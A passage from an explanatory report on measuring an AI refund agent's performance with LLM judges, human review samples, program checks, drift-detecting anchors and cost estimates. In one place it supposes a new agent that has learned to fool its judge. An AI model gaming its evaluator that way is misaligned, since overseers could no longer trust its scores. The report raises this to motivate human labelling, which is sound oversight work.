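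The third way to direct human effort is to have a person review every decision above a certain cost. The shop could have a manager approve any refund over $500 before the agent pays it, regardless of the judge's score. This limits the largest losses, including those from errors that all judges share. But large refunds aren't typical, so their error rate doesn't apply to the rest.

The shop can still use all the labels for one estimate if it knows the probability π with which it chose each episode for review:

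corrected number of passes = judge's passes + Σ (human verdict − judge's verdict) / π

Suppose the judge passes 8,000 of 10,000 episodes. Managers read all 200 expensive episodes (π = 1) and find 20 false passes and 5 false fails, a net correction of −15. Reviewers also read a random 196 of the other 9,800 (π = 0.02) and find 12 false passes and 4 false fails, a net correction of −8, which scales up by 50 to −400. The corrected pass rate is (8,000 − 15 − 400)/10,000, or about 76%. If reviewers read only disagreements, unanimous episodes have π = 0, and no formula can recover the errors in them. The shop should therefore audit at least a small random share of the unanimous episodes.

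### Leaving some questions to a program

Ordinary code should handle the questions it can answer exactly, so that LLM judges and human reviewers don't spend time on them. Code can check most of the refund policy. It can count the days between delivery and the customer's report, look for an earlier refund on the order, and compare the payment with the price. It can also check the tool log to see whether the agent opened the order record before paying, which catches a careless agent even when the claim turns out to be valid.

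Im recommends turning each clause of a policy into a check on individual events in the log, and calls building and testing such checks the main problem the study leaves open. Im also suggests rerunning the simpler check for unexpected database changes on every new version of an agent, and sending human reviewers only the episodes whose result has changed.

The shop should also test its code on deliveries 29, 30 and 31 days old, because if a programmer misreads the 30-day limit, the program will repeat the mistake on every refund. Someone first has to decide whether the delivery day counts.

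The LLM judge and the reviewers then handle only the questions that require reading, such as whether the customer described a fault or had changed her mind. These are harder on average than the questions the program now answers. The shop must measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again on the remaining questions, because the old figures included the easy cases.

### When a correction expires

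A correction reflects one judge's errors on one agent's episodes under one policy. GiveCare's rule is to remeasure after any change to a judge prompt, but a correction can also go out of date when the agent or the policy changes.

| What changes | What goes out of date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, judge prompt or wording of the rubric | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | Run the new judge on the episodes that people have already labelled |
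| Agent | Possibly both, because a new agent makes different mistakes | Label a random sample of the new agent's episodes |
| Mix of tasks | The pass rate, and the error rates if the judge finds some tasks harder | Take a new sample, or measure each type of task separately |
| Policy, or the rubric's definition of a good decision | The human labels themselves | Label the episodes again |

A change of judge takes the least work to deal with, since the old human labels still hold, but it can be the hardest to notice when another company runs the model. Having the judge rescore the same few episodes helps, and *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) makes this a formal test. A program mixes a fixed set of human-labelled episodes, called anchors, into the judge's regular work. Because the anchors never change, if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

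Repeatedly testing that gap with an ordinary 5% significance test doesn't work, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li found that this common practice raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method works like repeated betting. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and each time bets a little of it that the gap has moved. If the gap hasn't moved, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, however long the monitoring lasts. The actual alarm threshold is higher because the program watches several criteria in both directions. The method identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a change in the judge in all 60 runs.

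Anchors can't reveal that a new agent has learned to fool the judge, because the new agent didn't produce any of the anchor episodes. Detecting this requires people to label the new agent's episodes, and the original reviewers may no longer be available. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, notes that an organisation gradually loses access to its experts and that new ones would give different numbers. The shop could have new reviewers label some old episodes as well, to find out whether they are stricter than the original reviewers.

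### What a month of scoring might cost

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refund claims a month, and the shop wants to know the true pass rate to within 5 points. At Im's prices, it would cost about $24 for the small judge to read every episode twice and about $300 for Sol to read every episode. If two reviewers label each episode, each taking 12 minutes at the $30 an hour assumed earlier, each episode costs $12 to label, not counting time spent settling disagreements. The table uses PPI++ and the same 56.8% pass rate as before.

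| Design | Human labels | Judge | Reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people score every episode | 10,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Random human sample only | 393 | $0 | $4,716 | $4,716 |
| Sample and gpt-4.1-mini | 389 | $24 | $4,668 | $4,692 |
| Sample and gpt-5.6 Sol | 311 | $300 | $3,732 | $4,032 |
| Sample and the invented judge, at Sol's price | 110 | $300 | $1,320 | $1,620 |

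Sampling, which needs no judge, saves the most by far. The small judge saves the shop $24 a month, which is well within the error of these estimates. Sol saves about $700, and paying for a better rubric or judge prompt could save much more if it brought the judge's performance close to that in the last row. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the cost of reviewers in each sampled design.

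An LLM judge can be worth buying even when it barely improves the estimate of the average score, because it can score the thousands of episodes outside the human sample. If two judges disagreed on 6.5% of refunds, as in the calculation above, escalating those 650 episodes to one human reviewer would cost $3,900, nearly as much as the whole random sample. The reviewer would still not see about 480 episodes that both judges got wrong. Checking the judge costs much less. Having Sol rescore 100 anchors every week would add about $13 a month, plus a one-time cost of $1,200 for the human labels.
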